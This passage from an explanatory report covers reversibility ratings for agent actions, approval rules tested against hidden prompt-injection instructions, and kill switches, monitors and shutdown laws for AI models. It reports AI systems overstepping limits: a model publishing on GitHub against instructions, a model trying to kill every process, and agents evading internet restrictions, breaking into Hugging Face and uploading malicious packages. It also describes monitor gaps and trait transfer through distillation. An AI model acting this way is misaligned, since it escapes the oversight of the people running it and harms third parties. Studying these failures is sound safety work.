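An action is R1 only if it meets all three of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration: a full record, the authority to write it back, and no outside observers. The PocketOS deletion failed the authority condition because only Railway could recover the data, so it was R3 at best. Railway's 48-hour window lets customers cancel a deletion themselves. But Waghmare and Sufi also put actions that affect a service's availability in R3, so deleting a live database would probably still require approval.

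Disclosure is always R4 because it permanently fails the third condition, even if the company deletes the message. An operator may lower the class of most actions by recording a reason, such as a backup taken beforehand, but not the class of a disclosure. If an edit to a shared file notifies colleagues as a side effect, the rating covers only the edit. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reviewers could reasonably disagree about this.

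Their software looks up the tool an agent tries to use and checks the details of the request. By default, it asks a person about anything from R2 upwards and leaves R0 and R1 to the agent's existing permissions. It treats unknown tools as R4. The software does not make backups, but it can count an edit to a private file as R1 if the operator's system saves the old version first. If that save fails, the edit goes back to R4.

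Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. They put 62.1% in R0, where nothing needs undoing, 21.5% in R4, where the action cannot be undone, and 16.5% in the three classes between. Among tools that change anything, more than half were R4. If these ratings are roughly right, operators will have to make many actions reversible themselves, with backups and delays.

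### What the approvals would catch

Waghmare and Sufi then tested the scale on 2,158 recorded agent runs. In 949 of them, the researchers who made the recordings had hidden malicious instructions in material that the agent would read. The other 1,209 were harmless. For each recorded action, Waghmare and Sufi worked out whether a given rule would have required a person's approval. Their own rule also takes into account earlier actions in the session. Once the agent has read data, the rule requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the operator has already approved the destination.

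The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these they could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Harmful actions sent for approval, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes, following the session | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

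Reversibility Classes caught 11 more harmful actions than the simple rule about changes, with nine extra requests. The entire gain came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, as the last row shows. An operator could probably get much of the benefit by adding that precaution to the simpler rule.

The scale did not reduce the number of interruptions, although Waghmare and Sufi had hoped it would. It triggered a request for more than one in five of the agents' actions in harmless runs, or about 1.6 requests per run. A company that gave its agents 1,000 such tasks a day would receive almost 1,600 requests, which would take one person nearly nine hours at 20 seconds each. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

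These results show only when the rule would have triggered a request for approval. A tired employee might have approved the harmful action anyway, and an agent that was refused might have tried something else. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and newer agents may attempt different actions. The 29 attacks are also a selected group, since Waghmare and Sufi left out 18 successful attacks they could not trace to a particular action.

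The ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample deliberately overrepresented tools from the middle classes, where disagreement was greatest. Weighting each class by its share of all 536 tools raises agreement from about 51% to about 74%.

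The disagreement about R1, the class in which an agent may act without asking, is more worrying than the overall figure. The draft put 31 tools in R1, but the review left only one there and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. Some of these changes may reflect excessive caution about who might have seen the result. But if the review is more accurate, an operator who relied on the draft would let agents take many actions that are harder to undo than they look.

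Many tools already carry labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels to their own scale for 481 tools, and for 118 of them the result differed from the class in their draft. The makers' labels cannot express R2 because they don't show whether a refund or a second step would put things right.

### Undoing one change without losing another

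Restoring an old copy can erase good changes made after it was saved. Suppose an agent rewrites a company's price list at nine in the morning, and at eleven an employee corrects a phone number in the same file. At noon somebody notices that the prices are wrong and restores the copy saved before nine. This fixes the prices but also undoes the employee's correction.

Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a small text file. Restoring the saved copy erased a colleague's later work every time. Restoring it only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit protected the colleague's work, but left the agent's mistake for a person to sort out. A merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when they were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge also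 left the decision to a person.

Databases and code have the same problem. In one test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and undoing the agent's action by deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked as it had at the start, so it would have passed a check that compared it only with its earlier state. In another test, a colleague saved a new version of some code after the agent had saved its own. The usual command for undoing the last saved version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's.

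Replit's rollback in 2025 had a similar drawback. In a description quoted by The Stack, Replit warned that a rollback reversed the user's edits as well as the agent's, along with any database changes. A rollback like this is easy to use a minute after a mistake, but a week later it may do more harm than the mistake, because it would also erase other people's work.

The tests were small and artificial, and nobody edited a file during the rollback, which could cause further trouble. Still, they show why an "undo" button is weak evidence that an action belongs in R1. An action may also be reversible on one computer but not on another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing an unsaved draft in a plain text box, reopening the tab restored the text in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

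### OpenAI's long-horizon model

An operator can also reverse the decision to let an agent work alone. In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a new model that could work on one problem for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026), the company paused access after staff saw unwanted behaviour that its tests had not revealed. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get past it.

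In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, and the model published its method there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and at least six later record entries cited it. Under Reversibility Classes, this was an R4 action. It seems to have done little harm, but OpenAI could not have taken back something dangerous either.

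OpenAI had been checking the model's actions one at a time, but it found that each step in a long task could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. It therefore built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it so the user can review what the model has done and decide whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and made its work easier for users to inspect.

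Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier incidents with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it could on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out. Had it succeeded, someone might have lost unsaved work, so a low-severity action can still be hard to undo.

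OpenAI then gave staff limited access again. By July 20 the model had been back in use for several weeks, and OpenAI reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards in that time. The company had deliberately made the first version of the safeguards conservative, and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. OpenAI later planned to loosen Astra's safeguards in the same way.

OpenAI is the only source for how well the new safeguards work. The Hugging Face break-in happened that same month, during a test rather than in ordinary staff use. It therefore does not contradict OpenAI's report, but it shows that a few quiet weeks in one setting are limited evidence about another. The new monitor can pause a single session without stopping the whole model, but it may be less effective against groups of agents that adapt to a restriction together.

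## What remains after a model is withdrawn: code, data and derived models

The US directive that shut off Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026 did not affect software the model had already written. A month earlier, Fable 5 had rewritten Bun, a toolkit for running programs in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had been worried about crashes caused by memory errors. Bun was written in the Zig programming language. Another language, Rust, prevents many of these errors unless a programmer switches off its checks.

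In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun's code into Rust. He spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. After one copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes and another fixed them. Sumner supervised, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so he has an interest in how the work is presented, but the code is public.

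Anthropic began shipping the Rust version of Bun inside Claude Code on June 17, five days after the government cut off the model that wrote it. Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. The stable release followed on August 20, in *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026).

Bun would have kept running even if Fable 5 had never come back, because the finished code doesn't need the model. To undo the rewrite in Rust, Sumner's team would have to return to the last Zig version. That was easy in May, but by July it would have brought back 128 bugs that Sumner says the Rust version fixes, and now it would also remove features added since.

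The team could instead translate Bun again. Sumner writes that until very recently choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his, and Fable 5 made it reversible for the price of a house. So a strong model can make some older decisions easier to undo, as long as people still have access to a model of similar ability.

His team can probably maintain the new code without Fable 5, because he had the model keep the structure of the original. He says anyone who understood the Zig can understand the Rust. Bun's tests, which make more than a million checks, are written in a third language and work on both versions. The tests still missed some errors, and the team has found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite introduced. Code that a model writes from scratch has no earlier version that people understood.

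### How much of the code is AI-written

Anthropic and Google both say that AI writes most of their new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

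Both companies sell AI coding tools and produce their own figures. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that 2025 press reports of Claude writing 90% of Anthropic's code were probably untrue. Shares elsewhere are lower. Fortune (2026) cites a *Science* study that found AI had written about 29% of the Python functions that US programmers put on GitHub.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since called the percentage of code written by AI no longer meaningful, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. He prefers to cite the first four weeks after Google gave its engineers Argon, an internal coding agent, when code submissions rose by 30% and rollbacks fell by a third. Fewer rollbacks are a good sign, but four weeks is too short to show problems that appear only once other code depends on a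 change.

### How long the code lasts

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tested the suspicion that AI-written code is disposable, meaning that programmers accept it quickly and soon replace it. They tracked 648,959 lines that people and agents had added to 215 open-source projects, following each line from the day it was merged to the end of 2025, a period of at least five months. By the end, programmers or agents had changed 34.5% of the human lines, 24.1% of the lines from assistants that work under a developer's supervision, such as GitHub Copilot, and 38.0% of the lines from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous software engineer. Every pull request is weighted equally in these percentages, so a few enormous ones do not dominate the result.

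Other researchers disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. The same team investigated why in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), by running 88 versions of the analysis with different measurement choices. Code from supervised assistants was almost never shorter-lived than human code. For Devin, 15 of 22 versions showed that people changed its code sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but only 3 did when the calculation allowed for lines in the same project tending to change together.

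Whichever comparison is right, most of the agents' code stayed in place for months, far longer than the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. Code may last because it works, because nobody runs it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it, so its survival doesn't show that it is good.

### Who can look after it

People made most of the later changes to code written by agents, under every measure that Rahman and colleagues tried. When an agent made the change, it was almost always the one that had written the code. Withdrawing an agent would therefore remove one of the code's maintainers but leave the main ones. This is less reassuring for newer code, because the code studied dates from before August 2025, when people still wrote much more of the code around it.

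Maintaining the code a withdrawn model wrote depends on whether anyone has read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, and output per developer had doubled.

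| Measure | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of reviews with comments also fell, so roughly four times as many changes as before were merged without a written comment from a human reviewer. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes, and follow-up fixes did not become more common. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say these measures could miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

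The developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so we can't tell from the study exactly how much of the gain came from the tools. A more cautious estimate of the effect is about 1.5 times instead of 2. The company also had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, and gains were much smaller in its older code. Other firms may see less output and less strain on reviewers.

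A company that lost all its AI tools at this point would have a large body of code that its staff had approved but often not studied. It might also have fewer junior programmers, who have traditionally learned a codebase by fixing its small faults. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic has fallen from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all technical hires. Losing only one model would be a much smaller problem, because another can usually read the same code.

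### Outputs that become training data

People also publish articles, reviews, forum answers and code written by models. Automated crawlers copy these pages into large collections, from which developers select text to train new models. A model can therefore influence later models, including those of other companies, after its developer has switched it off. Bun's Rust code, for example, is on GitHub, where developers collecting public code for training can find it.

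Much of this influence is harmless and some is helpful, but repeatedly training models on earlier models' output can do damage. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text written by its predecessor, then repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later work found that this decline largely disappears if developers keep the original human writing and add the new text to it, which is closer to what they actually do.

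Removing a withdrawn model's text from a data collection is hard. A developer can leave out pages published after a certain date, but this also discards everything people have written since. It can drop websites known to publish AI text, or use a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a passage. Suppose a collection has a million pages, of which the withdrawn model wrote 50,000. A detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the others would remove 45,000 of the model's pages and 19,000 other pages, and miss 5,000 of the model's. Detectors also have trouble telling one model's writing from another's and recognizing model text that a person has edited. Anyone who copied the collection earlier still has the unfiltered version.

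### Models trained on other models

A developer can also deliberately train a model on another model's outputs. In this method, called distillation, the developer sends a large number of questions to the first model (the teacher), saves the answers, and trains a second model (the student) to give similar ones. Distillation is a normal way for a company to make small, cheap models from its own large one. It needs only the teacher's answers, so limiting a model to hosted access does not prevent it.

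In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. OpenAI complained to a US congressional committee about DeepSeek in the same month. Both accusers compete with the companies they accuse, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model trained on them improved. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's share might improve particular skills but could account for only a small part of a model. Critics also noted that Anthropic had trained Claude on other people's writing, often without asking.

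Closing the accounts stops the copying but does not recover the answers already saved. All three companies publish weights for some of their models, so abilities copied from a hosted model could end up in open-weight models that nobody can recall.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A student model may also pick up its teacher's traits when nobody can see them in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format. They then trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. It said owls more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before training. Lists from a teacher without the owl instruction did not have this effect.

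The researchers repeated the experiment with a teacher that had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, had become hostile in ordinary conversation. They also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to neutral questions, such as recommending violence, nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher.

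The effect mostly vanished when teacher and student came from different base models, the trained models from which developers make specialised versions. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the trait to Alibaba's Qwen model. Cloud, Le and colleagues also give a mathematical reason, which applies when teacher and student start with the same weights. They prove that if the teacher has moved a small step away from those weights, a small training step on any of its outputs cannot move the student further from the teacher, and generally brings it closer.

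The experiments trained student models on ten passes through one teacher's answers, so the effect is probably much weaker when a model's outputs are a small part of a huge dataset. Because the effect depends on teacher and student sharing a base model, a rival that distils Claude into its own model would probably copy its skills without any hidden quirks. Anthropic is more exposed, because it may train new versions of Claude on the outputs of an older one with the same base. If it withdraws a model for a hidden fault, it should find out which of its other models learned from that model, even if the training data looked clean. Open-weight models carry the same risk, since thousands of people may retrain the same base.

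### Labels, deletion orders and unlearning

To repair what a withdrawn model left behind, people first have to find it. By default, Claude Code adds a line to each code change naming Claude as co-author, often with the exact model. Hua checked 200 pull requests whose descriptions named a model, and in 96% to 99% of them that name matched the one in the code changes. If Fable 5 turned out to write a particular kind of security flaw, a company could search for its name and examine those changes first.

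Such labels are easy to lose, because programmers can turn them off or paste in code from a chat window, which leaves no record. They can also be wrong about who did the work. Rahman and colleagues inspected a sample of 325 pull requests attributed to agents and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 20 of them. Even correct labels only identify which changes to check. If a company had 10,000 labelled changes and a reviewer needed 20 minutes for each, the review would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. Another model could do much of the checking if the company trusted it.

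US regulators have required some companies to delete models built on data they should not have had. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, ordered the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete the face-recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 it reached a similar settlement with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by requiring the company to tell outside firms that had received its customers' images to delete them and anything built from them.

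These orders worked on fairly small models whose holders the agency could identify. A large language model costs far more to replace and may have thousands of holders. The agency also issued the orders to punish the way companies got their data, and it would need other legal grounds to order the deletion of a model that was merely dangerous. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it had to destroy the pirated files but no models.

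Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove part of what a model learned and keep the rest. The only certain method is to train the model again without the unwanted data, which for a leading system could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model does badly on the unwanted material and about as well as before on everything else, but they may hide knowledge without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models treated this way still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. After the researchers compressed the models to a quarter of their usual precision or less, as people often do, the figure rose to 83%.

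Unlearning is therefore most useful for a hosted model, because the developer can keep outsiders from compressing or retraining it. Someone must also specify what the model should forget. That is possible for a set of books or the recipe for a poison, but in the owl experiment there was no list of numbers to remove. A student model that learned from the original before unlearning keeps what it learned, and only the people who hold the student can apply unlearning to it.

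## Emergency shutdown: what developers have built and what laws require

When a model is doing damage, people need to stop it before they start the cleanup, which can take months. An emergency shutdown, often called a kill switch, is a prepared procedure for stopping a model from running. In September 2026 OpenAI found a gap in its own procedure. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, a research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should have stopped automatically, but it kept going, and staff were confused about whether it was supposed to stop. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

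### Control Room

On November 9 OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off any job in its research systems, such as a training run, an evaluation or a large batch of data processing. Researchers write the job's code, which sends requests to an inference engine, the software that runs the model on OpenAI's processors.

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) describes how the kill switch works. Each job registers with Control Room before it starts, under an approved safety case (a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run), and receives an ID that it attaches to every request. Before generating anything, the engine checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks its ID as stopped in Control Room. The job's code keeps running, but the engine rejects its requests,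 so a bug in the researchers' code can't prevent the stop.

The process takes at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the instruction, according to OpenAI's post as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. OpenAI attributes the delay to caching, in which engines briefly reuse a recent permission because there are too many requests to check each one. It hopes to reduce the delay to zero.

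If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. If the engines kept running without permission, anyone who knocked out Control Room would also disable the kill switch. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt all the research that depends on it. OpenAI can probably tolerate that, since a lost hour mostly delays experiments, but a hospital that used a model during emergencies might not be able to. Control Room covers only research. OpenAI has said that its customer-facing systems are already more centralised and have tools for shutting down deployments quickly, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI Deploys 'Control Room' Kill Switch to Halt Models in 35 Seconds*.

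Control Room stops a model's output but does not reverse what the model has already done. If the model has started a program on another machine, that program could keep running after the model stops. Control Room also cannot stop a model running from stolen weights, because a thief's servers would not check with it.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

The 35 seconds begin only when a person or monitor decides to stop a job. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company makes that decision. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any visible reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. The most serious alerts page the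 safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

The process from the first sign of trouble to the halt could therefore take about an hour, of which Control Room accounts for about 1%. Detecting problems and deciding faster would help much more than eliminating Control Room's delay. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove the wait for a person. Some harm would still happen before the shutdown. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so an emergency stop cannot replace limits on what an agent may do.

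Under the 30-minute rule, staff pause a job when in doubt, which makes sense when a pause is cheap. Suppose pausing a job costs $50,000 in idle processors and delayed work, and letting a real attack continue would cost $10 million. Staff should pause the job if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the alert is genuine. If they could stop the attack only by closing a data centre, at a cost of $5 million, they would need to be more than 50% sure.

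The monitoring covers training by trial and error and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI says the present system would have paged its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied that incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar one.

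### What other companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published more about detecting suspicious behaviour than about shutting models down. Its monitors can flag such behaviour, stall a risky action and alert a person. Axios reports that Anthropic tested them with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. METR then spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A shutdown procedure that waits for an alert would not stop the attacks that the monitors miss.

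MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the business software company Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch to companies that run agents. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, everything on the company's account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to act. This suits companies that rent their models because, as Alex Goryachev (2026) points out, they can shut down only their own connection to the model. He advises them to settle who is responsible for a shutdown before signing a contract.

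### What the laws would require

Governments have so far mostly debated whether officials should have the power to order a shutdown. Such an order takes effect only as fast as the company can carry it out, so some proposals would also require companies to maintain a way to stop their models, and a few would require them to test it. OpenAI's September failure supports such tests, because staff expected an automatic stop and discovered during a real incident that it did not work.

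| Measure | What would trigger an order | Who could give it | How a company could challenge it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | European Commission | EU courts | Power available since August 2, 2026; no published use |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | A "covered incident" | Secretary of Homeland Security | Presumably a federal lawsuit | Introduced July 23, 2026; sent to a House committee |
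| California panel's proposal | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | State officials | Presumably the state courts | Recommended November 18, 2026; needs legislation |
| UK amendment NC12 | AI contributes to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | High Court | Government rejected a shutdown power on September 11, 2026 |

Of the four, only the European Union has a power already in force. The Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, and can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that outsiders do not know whether the Commission has used the power, because its AI Office publishes nothing about it.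 The AI Act does not expressly require a kill switch. This may matter little for a hosted product, since a company can comply by no longer offering it in Europe.

However, Article 93 covers models on the market. OpenAI says the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that it had never put on the market. The Next Web notes that this makes it unclear whether the EU's incident-reporting rules applied. For the same reason, a market recall would probably not have covered the model.

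In the United States, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act twelve days after the Hugging Face attack began. The bill would create a power to order AI systems shut down and require developers to keep "the technical capability to throttle, suspend, or shut them down" and report incidents to the government, according to *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Lieu's office. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Meanwhile, members of Congress can only ask for information. In September, OpenAI told Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui that it was building automated shutdown, but it did not give them the logs of the attack.

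California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a panel of four experts after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents. The panel recommended a power to order shutdowns and a requirement that developers of large systems demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The demonstration requirement would be stricter than the federal bill, which would only require developers to keep the ability to shut down, though a single demonstration would become less convincing as the developer's systems changed. The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which would help officials learn of an emergency while they could still act. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has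 promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The British refusal

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, made the most detailed proposal, backed by 11 other MPs and the campaign group Control AI. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let the government create a last-resort power to shut down AI systems or whole data centres. Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could have reopened only once they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

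The minister would have had to give Parliament the reasons for an order within seven days. The text mentions the High Court only when discussing enforcement against operators suspected of breaking the rules, where the court could cancel the measures or award compensation. An operator could presumably also ask a court to review the original order, but a model might be off for days before a judge ruled.

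The Commons debated the amendment on June 16, four days after the US order on Fable 5. In September a Liberal Democrat peer, Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, arguing that the government lacked clear authority to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on September 11. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing models elsewhere. The government said companies were responsible for developing their products safely, and that it was considering whether more targeted measures were needed.

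The government has instead proposed a power over suppliers' customers. Under amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), ministers could order designated organisations, such as providers of essential services, to stop using a supplier's product if it posed a risk to national security. Each order would have to be necessary and proportionate, and allow reasonable time for any work it required. Ministers would have to consult the organisation and the supplier where practicable, unless this would harm national security, and could require both to keep the order secret. Such an order could remove a risky model from a power company's control room, but the model would keep running for everyone else. On October 19 the government also proposed measures to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according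 to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

### Is there anything to switch off?

Some critics think kill switches don't suit the way organisations use AI. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive at the data analytics company ThoughtSpot argues that most large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, and that turning them all off to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. He wants companies to instead map which accounts and networks each agent can reach, so they can cut off one system and leave the rest running.

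He is right that a company needs this map, which also makes a narrow emergency stop possible. Control Room can stop a single job, and MuleSoft's product can stop a single agent. He also says that no shutdown power would have prevented two of this year's accidents, because they came from badly configured and poorly monitored systems. In one, Anthropic's models reached real systems during tests that were supposed to be isolated. In the other, a swarm of OpenAI agents reportedly uploaded more than 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a public code library. He is probably right about how these accidents began, but a shutdown can still limit an accident that lasts. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and a stop on the first day could have prevented much of it.

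A shutdown can also harm people who depend on services that share the same equipment. NC12 would have allowed ministers to close an entire data centre, which might also run a hospital's records or a bank's payments. A-Team Insight warns that, without tested plans and a record of which services depend on which systems, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services far beyond the original incident. This is a strong reason to require drills, which can show what else would go down while the operator still has time to separate it. Customers also need their own fallbacks, and preparing one takes much longer than issuing a shutdown order.

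### Who holds the switch

Governments could also misuse the power, or use it in good faith on weak evidence. In the June debate, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited the order on Fable 5 as a reason to worry about depending on foreign technology (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Another MP said Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the related argument that Britain needs both to rely less on foreign technology and to be able to shut down dangerous systems at home.

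A narrow trigger is probably the best protection against misuse of a shutdown power. NC12 required reasonable grounds to believe that AI had contributed to an actual failure or breach and that this posed a catastrophic risk. On the public evidence, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would probably not have met that test. But the same test could stop a minister from acting on a credible warning before any system had failed. California's condition, that a company must first have refused to act, protects less than it appears to, because a company may refuse in good faith. Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked because it disagreed that the model was dangerous. Someone independent has to judge the evidence in such a dispute. The panel's proposal to license auditors, and perhaps to have the state assign them to developers, could help if the auditors had access to the model before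 the emergency.

### Models on other people's servers

The British government's objection about models elsewhere is partly correct. A-Team Insight notes that a domestic order may reach one part of a service while the model or its backup runs in another country. But supporters of NC12 were also concerned about dangers within Britain. When MPs proposed it, Andrea Miotti, who runs Control AI, argued that the power would help if attackers used data centres in Britain or someone developed a dangerous system there, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A country that hosts few of the largest models would gain less from such a power than the United States, where an order to one company can stop a model worldwide. No government can stop an open-weight model this way when thousands of people have copies.

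Controls on the chips that run models could stop some of these copies. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence, so that whoever issued the licences could cut off a model's computing power by withdrawing them. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist, but that the think tank says they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. In 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, also called for hardware kill switches, saying in TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* that current safety software is designed on the assumption that people can switch the machines off. Researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system that tried to avoid being shut down.

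Licensed chips would give whoever controls the licences a power over other countries much like the one that alarmed those countries in June. The think tank suggests that countries with access to advanced chips coordinate so that all advanced chips contain the mechanism. Any country that stayed out could still run models on chips without it, as could anyone who bought such chips before the agreement.

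## Reversal by design in nuclear waste, medicines and river management

Hardly anyone has tried an AI kill switch in a real emergency, but people in some older fields have spent decades trying to keep large decisions reversible. Nuclear waste agencies plan how to retrieve buried waste. Medicines regulators approve some drugs early, on condition that they can withdraw them later. The US government has used a dam on the Colorado River for experiments since the 1990s. The results are mixed, and AI developers can learn at least as much from the failures as from the successes.

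### A scale for getting waste back

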